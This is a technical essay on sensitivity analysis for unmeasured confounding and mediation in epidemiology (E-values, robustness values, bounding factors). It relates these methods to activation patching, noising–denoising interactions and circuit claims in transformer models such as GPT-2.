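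An E-value describes a worst case. A confounder weaker than 3.41 on both links can't explain away a risk ratio of 2, but one of exactly that strength usually can't either, because the derivation assumes that every exposed person has it. If only half of them do, it produces a risk ratio of 1.63. Exceeding the E-value on one link isn't enough either. An observed risk ratio of 3 has an E-value of 5.45, but a confounder with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 can't explain it away, because its bounding factor is 2.24. Statisticians are still refining the bounds. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* identifies a region where the worst case is guaranteed to be attainable, and *Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives bounds that need one fewer parameter and are sometimes tighter.

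### Matched pairs and regressions

Rosenbaum's method is for studies that pair each treated person with a similar untreated one. It uses Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which a hidden difference could raise one member's odds of treatment above the other's. If Γ is 1, treatment within each pair was as good as random. The analyst raises Γ until the result stops being statistically significant.

Suppose that exactly one person fell ill in each of 100 pairs, and that in 80 pairs the treated person did. If treatment does nothing, the chance that the ill person is the treated one is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). With Γ = 2 this limit is two thirds, and 80 or more such pairs would occur less than 1% of the time. With Γ = 3 it is three quarters, and they would occur up to about 15% of the time. The conclusion that treatment has an effect therefore fails at some Γ between 2 and 3. Γ limits only the hidden cause's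 link with treatment, so its link with the outcome can be any strength, much as in Cornfield's original condition.

Risk ratios suit outcomes that either happen or don't. For outcomes on a continuous scale, researchers usually fit a linear regression, and Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a sensitivity analysis for it that measures the hidden cause in shares of variance. Their formula, which Zhang and Ding (2022) restate in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, is

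bias = √(R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × (s_Y / s_D)

R²_D is the share of the exposure's remaining variance that the hidden cause explains, after adjusting for the measured covariates. R²_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome, after adjusting for both the covariates and the exposure. s_D and s_Y are the standard deviations of the exposure and the outcome after these same adjustments. Calculating them doesn't require measuring the hidden cause, so we can estimate them from the data.

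The robustness value is the regression's counterpart of the E-value. Set both shares equal to a single value RV, and set the bias equal to the whole estimate. Dividing the estimate by s_Y/s_D gives f, which is also the absolute t-statistic over the square root of the degrees of freedom. That leaves RV/√(1 − RV) = f, and solving for RV gives

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With a t-statistic of 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f is 0.2 and the robustness value is 0.18. A hidden cause would have to explain 18% of the remaining variance in both the exposure and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero.

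A figure like 18% is hard to judge on its own, so Cinelli and Hazlett add a step called benchmarking, which compares the hypothetical hidden cause with a covariate that the researchers did measure. They work out how much variance the measured covariate explains beyond the other covariates, then calculate how the estimate would change if the hidden cause were equally strong, or twice as strong. Readers who know the subject can more easily judge whether the researchers missed a cause twice as strong as income than whether they missed one that explains 18% of the variance.

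### Why a randomised exposure isn't enough for mediation

The epidemiological method most similar to activation patching is mediation analysis, which divides an exposure's effect into an indirect part that runs through a chosen intermediate variable (the mediator) and a direct part that does not. Randomising the exposure removes confounding between the exposure and the other two variables, but a hidden cause can still affect both the mediator and the outcome.

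Zhang and Ding reanalysed an experiment at a rural secondary school in Peru. The original researchers randomly assigned 219 students to watch different videos, then measured their anaemia, cognitive function and school grades. In one video, a doctor encouraged students to take iron pills, while a placebo video did not mention iron. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so comparing their grades shows the video's total effect on grades. But the researchers did not assign anaemia at random. A long illness might cause both anaemia and poor grades, which would make anaemia seem to matter more than it does.

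Holding the mediator fixed can undo the balance that randomisation created. Students without anaemia in the placebo group are mostly those who were healthy to begin with. In the other group, the students without anaemia also include less healthy ones who took the pills because of the video. Comparing non-anaemic students across the two groups therefore means comparing healthier students with less healthy ones, a problem statisticians call collider bias.

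*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) shows that the bounding factor B also applies to mediation, with different ratios in it. The first is the largest factor by which the hidden cause can multiply the risk of the outcome among exposed people with the same value of the mediator. The second measures how much holding the mediator fixed unbalances the hidden cause between exposed and unexposed people. The true direct effect, as a risk ratio, is at least the observed one divided by B. The direct and indirect effects multiply to give the total effect, which is trustworthy because of randomisation, so the true indirect effect is at most the observed one times B.

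Their example concerns gene variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, with smoking as the mediator. The direct effect is a risk ratio of 1.72 (1.34–2.21), and a hidden cause could explain it away only if both ratios exceeded 1.72 and at least one reached 2.83. The variants are only weakly associated with smoking, so Ding and VanderWeele consider an imbalance of at most 1.40. B is then below 1.40 however strongly the hidden cause affects cancer, so it can't account for the whole 1.72. (Their preprint gives a threshold of 11.47 for this case, but by its own formula there is none.) Even to bring the lower end of the interval down to 1, the hidden cause would have to multiply the risk of cancer by 8.93.

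Few people have intuitions about the imbalance that arises from holding a mediator fixed. Smith and VanderWeele therefore proposed the mediational E-value in 2019, which approximates how strong a hidden cause would have to be in terms of its associations with the mediator and the outcome. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, reports mediational E-values of about 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men. A confounder would need risk ratios of that size with both the mediators and physical health to explain away the indirect effect.

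E-values can be small even in randomised trials. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours* reports on a trial that randomised groups of Australian adolescents. Most of the significant direct and indirect effects had E-values between 1.29 and 1.57. An E-value of 1.29 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.05.

For linear models, Zhang and Ding define a robustness value for mediation. It is the smallest share of the remaining variance in the exposure, the mediator and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to be able to explain to reduce an effect to zero. They apply it to survey data from 364 people to study whether positive life events make people happier by making them more grateful. The estimated direct effect (0.269) is larger than the indirect effect through gratitude (0.215) but more fragile, with a robustness value of 0.15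 compared with 0.27 for the indirect effect. So the size of an effect is a poor guide to its robustness when there is a mediator.

The Peruvian results were also benchmarked against gender, the most important measured covariate. A confounder between the mediators and grades would have to be at least 3.9 times as strong as gender to remove the indirect effect, and at least 5.5 times as strong to remove the direct effect. However, neither effect was statistically significant in the first place, so the robustness value for both confidence intervals is zero.

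Several hidden causes can bias an estimate more than one can. With several mediators, different confounders can distort different paths, and no single confounder can represent them all. In Zhang and Ding's simulations, robustness values for the indirect effect were about three quarters as large when the analysis allowed for several hidden causes as when it assumed only one.

### Tighter bounds and calibration

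The 2016 bounds give a lower limit on the direct effect and an upper limit on the indirect effect, but anyone claiming that a mediator is important needs a lower limit on the indirect effect. *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) gives upper and lower limits for both effects, but only for mediators with two values.

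Their limits are also sometimes much tighter. In one constructed example, the outcome has a probability of 0.54 without the exposure. With the exposure, and the mediator at the value it would have had without it, the estimated probability is 0.76. The 2016 formula implies that a confounder with both ratios at 2.13 could explain the difference away. But given the observed data, the true value of the second probability must be at least 0.59 whatever the confounder, so no confounder could explain the difference away. Such large gains are rare. Across a million random examples, the new lower limit was more than 20% closer to the truth in 4% of cases.

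All of these ratios suit yes-or-no outcomes best. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, derive bounds for differences in averages, which is also the form that a change in logit difference takes. Confounding between mediator and outcome can shift the estimate by at most

σ√(k(g − 1))

in each arm of the experiment. Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome that remains after accounting for the mediator and the measured covariates. The analyst chooses k, the share of that remaining variance that the hidden cause may explain, and g, the largest factor by which holding the mediator fixed may make any level of the hidden cause more common. The bound follows from the fact that a covariance can't exceed the product of two standard deviations. Because σ comes from the data, the analyst doesn't have to guess the hidden cause's effect in raw units.

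Ohnishi and Li apply this to an experiment with 265 people about how news stories frame immigration. The mediator is negative emotion, and the outcome is how much harm people expect from immigration, on a scale from 2 to 8. The indirect effect is about 0.59, and σ averages about 1.47. With k = 0.25 and g = 1.1, the possible shift is about 0.23 in each arm, or 0.46 in total, which is too small to overturn the effect. With k = 0.5, the total is about 0.66, which is large enough. A confounder that explains half of the remaining variance would be powerful, but it would need only a 10% imbalance.

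### What critics of the E-value object to

VanderWeele and Ding want every observational study of a causal question to report an E-value or some other sensitivity analysis. John Ioannidis and colleagues, and separately Sander Greenland, have criticised the E-value in particular. One objection is that it adds no information, because it is only a transformation of the effect size. The arithmetic supports this objection, since for any risk ratio of 2 or more, a reader can estimate the E-value to within 0.1 by doubling the risk ratio and subtracting 0.5.

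The best reply is that a change of units can still be useful, because it lets researchers compare the strength of a confounder with what is known about, say, mothers' smoking. They can't make that comparison directly with a risk ratio of 3.9 for infant deaths. VanderWeele and Ding suppose that smoking multiplies respiratory deaths by 4 and is twice as common among mothers who do not breastfeed. The bounding factor is then 1.6, so adjusting for smoking would leave a risk ratio of at least 2.4.

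Critics also object that a formula this simple invites automatic use. VanderWeele and Ding see the simplicity as an advantage, because investigators who choose their own sensitivity parameters can pick ones that make the result look robust. But they warn that a study's E-value must be read with the list of covariates it adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 is stronger evidence in a study that adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that adjusted only for college education, because the hidden cause must have an effect beyond that of the measured covariates. The E-value also covers only confounding, not measurement error, missing data or a change of population.

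Researchers can report an E-value without understanding the reasoning behind it. *Body Mass Index as a Potential Mediator*, a study of gout and high blood pressure, gives an E-value of 1.44 and explains it as the strength that the association between the exposure and the outcome would have to reach. It is actually the strength that the confounder's associations with the exposure and the outcome would have to reach. This one example doesn't show that the mistake is common.

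The most serious criticism of the E-value is that it doesn't measure how plausible a confounder of that strength is. VanderWeele and Ding accept this and leave the judgement to readers who know the subject. That worked for smoking, where the required strength was enormous and nobody could name a candidate. It works less well for an E-value of 1.5, which could be reassuring in one field and worthless in another. Benchmarking helps, but it assumes that the hidden cause is comparable to something the researchers measured. A study of the causes of lung cancer that didn't record smoking would have missed a factor that multiplies the risk about tenfold, and the covariates it did measure might not have shown that such a strong factor was possible.

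## What takes the place of the hidden cause in a neural network?

Fisher's gene has no counterpart in a patching experiment. The gene could have created a false link between smoking and cancer because nobody assigned people to smoke, so it might have influenced who did. In a patching experiment, the experimenter sets the head's output. Whatever normally determines that output no longer influences it, so no hidden factor can drive both the replaced output and the result.

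*CRAFT* (2026), a study of errors in medical vision-language models, describes how recording activations without changing them can mislead. A shortcut in the wording of a question may both activate a head and determine the answer, so the head looks important even if it contributes nothing. Setting the head's output directly cuts the link from the shortcut to the head and leaves all later computation as it was.

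A neural network has no hidden variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a deterministic causal model whose only outside input is the prompt, and a researcher can read every activation.

Patching also removes an obstacle that Ding and VanderWeele describe in mediation studies of people, one that would remain even if researchers could randomise the mediator. The indirect effect depends on what would happen to an exposed person whose mediator had the value it would have had without the exposure. Nobody can observe this combination, because a person can't be both exposed and unexposed, so researchers must rely on an assumption that no experiment can test. Patching creates this combination by running the model on one prompt with an activation stored from the other.

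Confounding can still enter when the experimenter chooses the prompts. Suppose someone compares angry conversations with calm ones, and most of the angry ones are about politics. Patching between the two sets measures a real effect, but the effect may come from the topic rather than the anger. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) therefore includes confounders in its causal graph for conversations. Matched pairs such as the IOI prompts largely avoid the problem because they differ only in the names.

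### What an E-value for a patch would mean

It would be easy to paste a patching result into the E-value formula. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly, and only 30% after a patch, the risk ratio is 3 and the E-value is 5.45. But the formula comes from the bounding factor B, in which RR1 is how many times as common the hidden cause is in the exposed group as in the unexposed group. A patching experiment runs every prompt both with and without the patch, so any property of the prompts is equally common in both groups. RR1 is therefore 1, and

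B = 1·RR2 / (1 + RR2 − 1) = 1

however large RR2 is. The figure of 5.45 would tell us how strong a confounder would have to be in an experiment that can't have one.

E-values do make sense for some other studies of language models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines which cues influence a model's comparison of two entities, such as their order in the prompt or their popularity. The study makes the measured cues independent of each other, but a popular entity may have unmeasured properties that also affect the answer. The E-value for the order cue is 3.28 in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The E-values for popularity and for how often terms occur together are only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a weak confounder could explain those results.

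### From an effect to a mechanism

More data doesn't remove the uncertainty in going from a patching study's measured effect to a claim about the mechanism. Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring each circuit's clean activations in corrupted runs. All of them recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour on average. With 95% confidence, 840 samples were enough to certify that the three name mover heads recover at least 95%, and 357 samples were enough for the 13-head circuit. We can therefore be confident that both circuits recover at least 95% and still not know whether the mechanism has 3 heads or 13. The name movers score so well partly because their stored activations already contain the results of earlier heads. Asiaee notes that the method solves the problem of estimating an effect but doesn't identify the causal structure behind it.

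The question from epidemiology therefore needs translating. Each of its threats has a rough counterpart:

| In epidemiology | In a patching study | How the claim fails | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | Unmodeled pathway or interaction | The circuit gets credit for something it doesn't do alone, or another route can replace it | Logits, or share of the total effect |
| Study population | Prompt distribution | The effect is different on other prompts | Change in the effect between sets of prompts |
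| Ill-defined treatment | Off-manifold patch | The effect depends on the particular replacement | Share of the effect that disappears in a more natural state |

The first row is the loosest analogy, because a hidden common cause makes the measured effect wrong, while an unmodeled pathway makes the conclusion wrong even though every measurement is correct. The second row is closer. A circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another, just as a drug trial in students may not predict the drug's effect in pensioners.

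### Multiple versions of treatment

The third row concerns an assumption that epidemiologists call consistency. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) explains it with an example in which some hospitals use a certain programme and others don't, and the outcome is deaths among newborns. Consistency means that a hospital that used the programme had the same outcome it would have had if someone had set it to use the programme. This can fail if the programme the researchers have in mind differs from what the hospitals actually did.

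VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery. If three surgeons perform an operation, each patient has three possible outcomes "with surgery", one per surgeon. If those outcomes are the same, the versions don't matter, which is called treatment-variation irrelevance. Otherwise researchers can treat each surgeon as a separate treatment or estimate an average over surgeons. A health service often needs the average, because it can't send every patient to its best surgeon. But the average depends on who operates. If survival is 90%, 80% and 40% with the three surgeons, the average is 70% when all three share the work equally and 85% when only the first two do.

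A mediator can also have several versions, which are different ways of reaching the same level. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone, with physical activity as the mediator and lower-limb function as the outcome. The analysis classed activity as "low" or "high" based on weekly energy use. This required the assumption that every way of reaching a given level has the same effect on lower-limb function, which the authors consider at best approximately true.

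Epidemiologists disagree about how serious the problem is. Hernán and Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency, because they don't specify how people's weight would change, and different ways of changing it may have different effects. Judea Pearl objected in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that obesity can have consequences even if nobody can set it directly.

In a neural network, the instruction "overwrite head 9.6 with this vector" has only one version, so consistency holds exactly. An experimenter can check this by overwriting the head with its own output and confirming that nothing changes. But claims about mechanisms are usually about a treatment such as "remove the information about which name repeats", which, like obesity, has several versions. Zero, mean and resample ablation are three of them, and resample ablation has a different version for each prompt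 that could supply the replacement. If these versions give clearly different effects, there is no single effect of removing the information.

The same goes for a faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that this changes the environment in which the circuit runs. As a result, a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another of the same size but reproduce the intact model's behaviour less well on new data.

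An off-manifold patch is a version of treatment that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example of how combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made, and it may be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved.

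Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, propose a way to measure the problem. After a patch, they limit each later MLP neuron to the range it occupies in natural runs with the same answer, then divide the resulting drop in logit difference by the model's typical logit difference. If these limits reduce a patched run's logit difference from 3 to 1, and 4 is typical, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

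Epidemiologists have recently begun to do sensitivity analysis for consistency as well. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with invented data on golfers. Those who putt on their second shot are ten times as likely to make a birdie (one stroke under par) as those who use an iron. Golfers mostly putt when the ball has landed near the hole, so the ball's position is a version of the treatment. The analysis defines K as the natural difference in the chance of a birdie between putting and using an iron, minus the difference if someone dictated the club. After allowing for differences in skill, the paper estimates that the natural difference is between 0.05 and 0.43. The true effect then lies between 0.05 − K and 0.43 − K, so a K of 0.05 would be enough to allow for no effect.

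K is hard to estimate for golfers, but in a network an experimenter can run many versions of a patch on the same prompt and compare them directly. However, a full comparison also requires a natural run in which the component has the patched value and everything else stays the same, and there may be no prompt that produces one.

### Two tipping points

No published study appears to have computed how strong an unmodeled pathway would have to be to overturn a claim about a patched circuit, whether as an E-value, a robustness value or any other tipping point. Several studies measure something related. Asiaee deals with sampling error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) bounds how much the dataset used to find a circuit can change before the circuit does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies eight choices that researchers make, including the type of ablation, the metric and the prompts. On one task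 in one model, the resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

The two formulas below do this for simple cases. They were constructed for this report from published parts: the faithfulness score, the logit difference and the idea of a threshold from sensitivity analysis.

The first is for the claim that a circuit accounts for at least a share τ of the total effect. Let T be the total effect, which is the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one. Let N be the effect that the experiment credits to the circuit, and let b be the part of N that the circuit doesn't deserve credit for. The claim is true if (N − b)/T is at least τ, so it fails once

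b > N − τT

With T = 4, N = 3.4 and τ = 0.7, the tipping point is 3.4 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.6 logits, or 15% of the total effect. The margin of 0.25 logits given earlier for the IOI circuit comes from the same calculation, with N = 3.10, τ = 0.8 and T = 3.56, the model's whole logit difference.

Undeserved credit can come from components left running outside the circuit, from an off-manifold state, or from an interaction. The worked example with two heads shows how much an interaction can matter. Suppose someone claims that head A accounts for at least 70% of the behaviour. Denoising A restores 3 of the 4 logits, so the tipping point is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 logits. If the heads' effects add up, noising A also removes 3 logits, and the claim holds under both methods. If the heads overlap, noising A removes only 1 logit. Either head can supply the other 2, which is ten times the tipping point, so the claim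 is neither true nor false until whoever makes it specifies how to assign credit for the overlap.

The formula expresses the claim and the threats to it in the same units. If N is 3.4 logits and a researcher finds that 0.3 of those came from a pathway outside the circuit, the claim of 70% still holds, but a claim of 80% fails because its margin is only 0.2 logits.

The second formula is for the claim that the behaviour stops without the circuit. The experimenter ablates the circuit and measures the logit difference D that remains. If c is the decision boundary, the value above which the behaviour counts as present, then the tipping point is

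c − D

Suppose that ablation lowers the logit difference from 4 to −0.5, and that the behaviour counts as present whenever the model prefers the right name, so c = 0. Another route would then need to add just over 0.5 logits to restore the behaviour. D already includes whatever the other routes contributed during the experiment, so the 0.5 logits must come on top of that, for example from a dormant pathway that becomes active on a new prompt.

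An average can make this claim look safer than it is. If D is normally distributed across prompts with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it is above zero on 31% of them, so the behaviour hasn't stopped. Supporting a claim about every prompt requires measuring the smallest distance to the boundary.

The boundary also depends on how people use the model. Language models often pick each token at random, according to its probability. With a logit difference of −0.5, a model choosing between two tokens would still pick the unwanted one 38% of the time. If the unwanted token is the start of a lie, a developer might accept it at most 1% of the time, which puts the boundary at about −4.6. An ablation that reaches −0.5 then fails, while one that reaches −6 leaves a margin of 1.4 logits.

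### What is easier and harder in a network

Cornfield and colleagues could only argue that nobody had proposed a strong enough hidden cause, but an interpretability researcher can look for one. Testing each of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit takes 118 patched runs per prompt. The researcher can then compare the largest effect with the tipping point, on the same prompts and in the same units. The researcher can also use the pathways already measured as benchmarks, which give some idea of how strong another one might be.

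Checking every pathway is difficult because pathways can work in combination. The 118 heads form 6,903 pairs, 266,916 triples and about 7.7 million groups of four. A model with 5,000 heads would have over 12 million pairs. Pathways can also run through MLP neurons, particular connections or directions in the residual stream, and there is no agreed list of these to check.

Testing components one at a time can miss a mechanism that depends on several of them. If a second mechanism needs three heads at once, restoring any one or two of them will have no effect. Adding up the effects of single heads therefore doesn't bound their joint effect, whereas Ding and VanderWeele's bound for confounding covers any number of hidden causes together.

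Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for interactions, and that this is infeasible for current models. They suggest grouping components by function to narrow the search. Wang and colleagues did something similar by hand when they knocked out the name movers together and discovered the backup heads. Grouping takes far fewer runs than a full search, but the researcher has to guess which components belong together.

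## How much of a patching effect depends on the rest of the model?

Four runs of the model are enough to measure how much one component's effect depends on everything else, which is useful because checking every combination of pathways is infeasible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues described this measurement in June 2026 and revised their paper in November. Noising and denoising the same component can give different results, and they measure the difference as the interaction effect.

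### Four runs

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M a component, so that M(a) is its activation on the clean prompt. Y is the logit difference. The four runs are:

- Y(a), the clean run;
- Y(a′), the corrupted run;
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with M's corrupted activation (noising);
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with M's clean activation (denoising).

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, and denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

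NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both formulas compare M's clean activation with its corrupted one. They differ only in whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt, so subtracting one from the other leaves the part of the effect that depends on the rest of the model:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Therefore NIE = PIE + INT. The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), is the effect of the rest of the model while M stays corrupted. PIE, PDE and INT add up to the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′).

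The table applies this to head A in the earlier two-head example, and adds a version in which the model needs both heads.

| | Heads add up | Heads overlap | Model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| PIE | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| INT | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| PDE | 1 | 3 | 0 |

INT is negative when the rest of the model can do some of what A does, and positive when A relies on the rest of the model. The formula for INT is symmetric in A and the rest of the model, so the interaction can't be attributed to either one alone. But A's noising effect includes all of INT, while its denoising effect includes none of it. If the model needs both heads, A and B each have a noising effect of 4 logits, which adds up to 8 logits when the total effect is only 4.

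Epidemiologists use the same four-term expression. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls it mediated interaction and presents it as one part of VanderWeele's four-way decomposition. Estimating it in people requires a "cross-world" independence assumption. Andrews and Didelez note in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) that critics consider this assumption hard to verify or to justify from background knowledge.

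### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows why a question like "which of the two figures is the real effect through the component?" can lack an answer. Its example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The researcher would have to give pneumonia two values at once, the value it would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value it would have without AZT for its effect on the antibiotics.

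Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it takes one value along one path and a different value along the other. They prove that if there is such a witness, even controlled experiments cannot in general determine the effect along a set of paths. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the effect can always be determined if there is no witness and the causal graph has no hidden variables.

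In a transformer, the residual stream is the recanting witness. When an experimenter noises one head, that head's output reflects the corrupted stream, but later layers still receive the clean stream through the path that bypasses the head. Every component has such a bypass, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the architecture creates this problem for every component.

The impossibility result does not apply to patching, since anyone can run the patched network. But the effect "through head 9.9" has no single value until the experimenter chooses which values the bypass takes. Using its values from the corrupted prompt gives the PIE, and using those from the clean prompt gives the NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the PIE is the path-specific effect with the bypass blocked, which is why they call it "pure". That convention is sensible, but blocking the bypass means holding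 it at its corrupted values, and a corrupted prompt is no more neutral than a clean one.

### How large the interaction can be

Avin and colleagues mention that linear models avoid the problem, which suggests that the size of the interaction depends on how nonlinear the network is. We can make this exact by treating everything after M as one function Ψ, which maps the residual stream at that point to a logit difference. Switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes M's output by a vector δ_M and the bypass by a vector δ_B. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B.

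Denoising moves along the side δ_M with the bypass corrupted, and noising compares the ends of the opposite side, where the bypass is clean. If Ψ has the same slope along both sides, the two results agree. The interaction is therefore the change in this slope as the bypass moves, which is a second derivative:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of ∇²Ψ, the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives. An average can't exceed the largest value, which gives the bound

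|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max‖∇²Ψ‖

The interaction is at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance its bypass moves, and the maximum curvature of the later layers over the parallelogram.

The overlapping heads can be used to check this limit. Let x be 0 when head A is corrupted and 1 when it is clean, let y do the same for head B, and let Ψ = 3x + 3y − 2xy, which reproduces the table. The curvature is 2 and both changes have length 1, so the limit is 2, and the interaction of −2 has exactly that magnitude. If a corrupted prompt changed A's output only half as much, the interaction would halve to −1.

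INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the effects of moving the two are additive, as they are when the later layers are linear over the parallelogram. But the later layers can be strongly nonlinear without any interaction, for example if they process the component and its bypass separately and add the results. The bound requires a smooth Ψ. GPT-2 and most newer designs meet this requirement, but networks with ReLU units don't, because ReLU has a kink at zero. The conditions for zero interaction also apply to ReLU networks.

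Two of the three factors come straight from stored activations, which makes the bound usable for sensitivity analysis. The analyst measures the distances and asks how much curvature it would take to overturn a claim. Suppose the claim has a margin of 0.6 logits, the component moves by 5 units and its bypass by 20. An interaction can then overturn the claim only if the curvature exceeds 0.6 / (5 × 20) = 0.006 logits per squared unit. (This threshold is a rearrangement of the published bound, not a published measure.)

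The four runs give INT exactly for one component and one pair of prompts, so the threshold isn't needed there. It would be more useful for replacement values or prompts that nobody has patched yet. However, the bound assumes that both changes point in the direction of sharpest curvature. That is unlikely in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the true interaction may be far smaller than the bound. The maximum curvature is also hard to compute for a large model. The bound is currently more useful for explaining when interactions are small than for proving that they are.

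### When noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by NIE and by PIE in several models and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation reached 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. It was only 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task, in which the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. In these last two cases, a head's rank under noising barely predicts its rank under denoising.

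The choice of corrupted prompt alone can make a large difference. The June version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.92 for IOI in GPT-2 small when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, but 0.51 with ABC prompts. This fits the bound, since a smaller change to the prompt should move the activations less. The paper also reports that INT grew in proportion to the distance when six IOI heads were moved gradually between their clean and corrupted activations.

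Similar prompts may also explain an older result. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) studied gender bias by changing "nurse" to "man" in prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measuring the change in the probability of "he" relative to "she". In the paper's example, this ratio rose from 0.14 to 13.1. The paper found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, meaning the interaction was small, and called this surprising for a nonlinear model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reply that changing a profession moves the activations only a little, so this result doesn't show that interactions are generally negligible.

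The amount of text that changes is a poor guide, though. The corrupted Greater-Than prompt replaces only the last two digits of the first year with "01", yet that task has the lowest correlation. Researchers would have to measure the distance between the activations, and even that wouldn't account for the curvature.

### Benchmarks with too little interaction

Researchers test circuit-finding methods on models whose true circuit they know. Some of these models come from Tracr, which compiles a short human-written program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found near-zero INT in 99 of 129 compiled benchmark programs. Noising and denoising agree on these 99, so a method that succeeds on them has not been tested on the interactions that make GPT-2 difficult, and the benchmarks understate the problem.

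The other 30 programs show that known circuits can have interactions too. The June version had argued that compiled models have none because they are piecewise linear, but a piecewise linear model can have interactions if the four runs fall on different linear pieces. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(x + y − 1, 0) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so its interaction is 1. Benchmark designers could report results for such programs separately.

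Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a similar contrast using different tests. They tested whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing the circuit removes all information about the task, and whether all its connections are necessary. Both of the compiled circuits they tested passed all three tests, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three.

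### The heads of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is good for studying interactions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by other means. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head on 1,000 pairs of clean and ABC prompts. The table gives the average effects in logits for one or two heads from most groups, with each head's rank among all 144.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
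|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

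Head 9.9 adds 2.575 logits when everything else is corrupted, but removing it from an intact model lowers the logits by only 0.294, because other heads make up for most of the loss. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head by denoising but ranks third from the bottom by noising, because noising it improves the model's performance. The S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks 133rd by denoising and first by noising.

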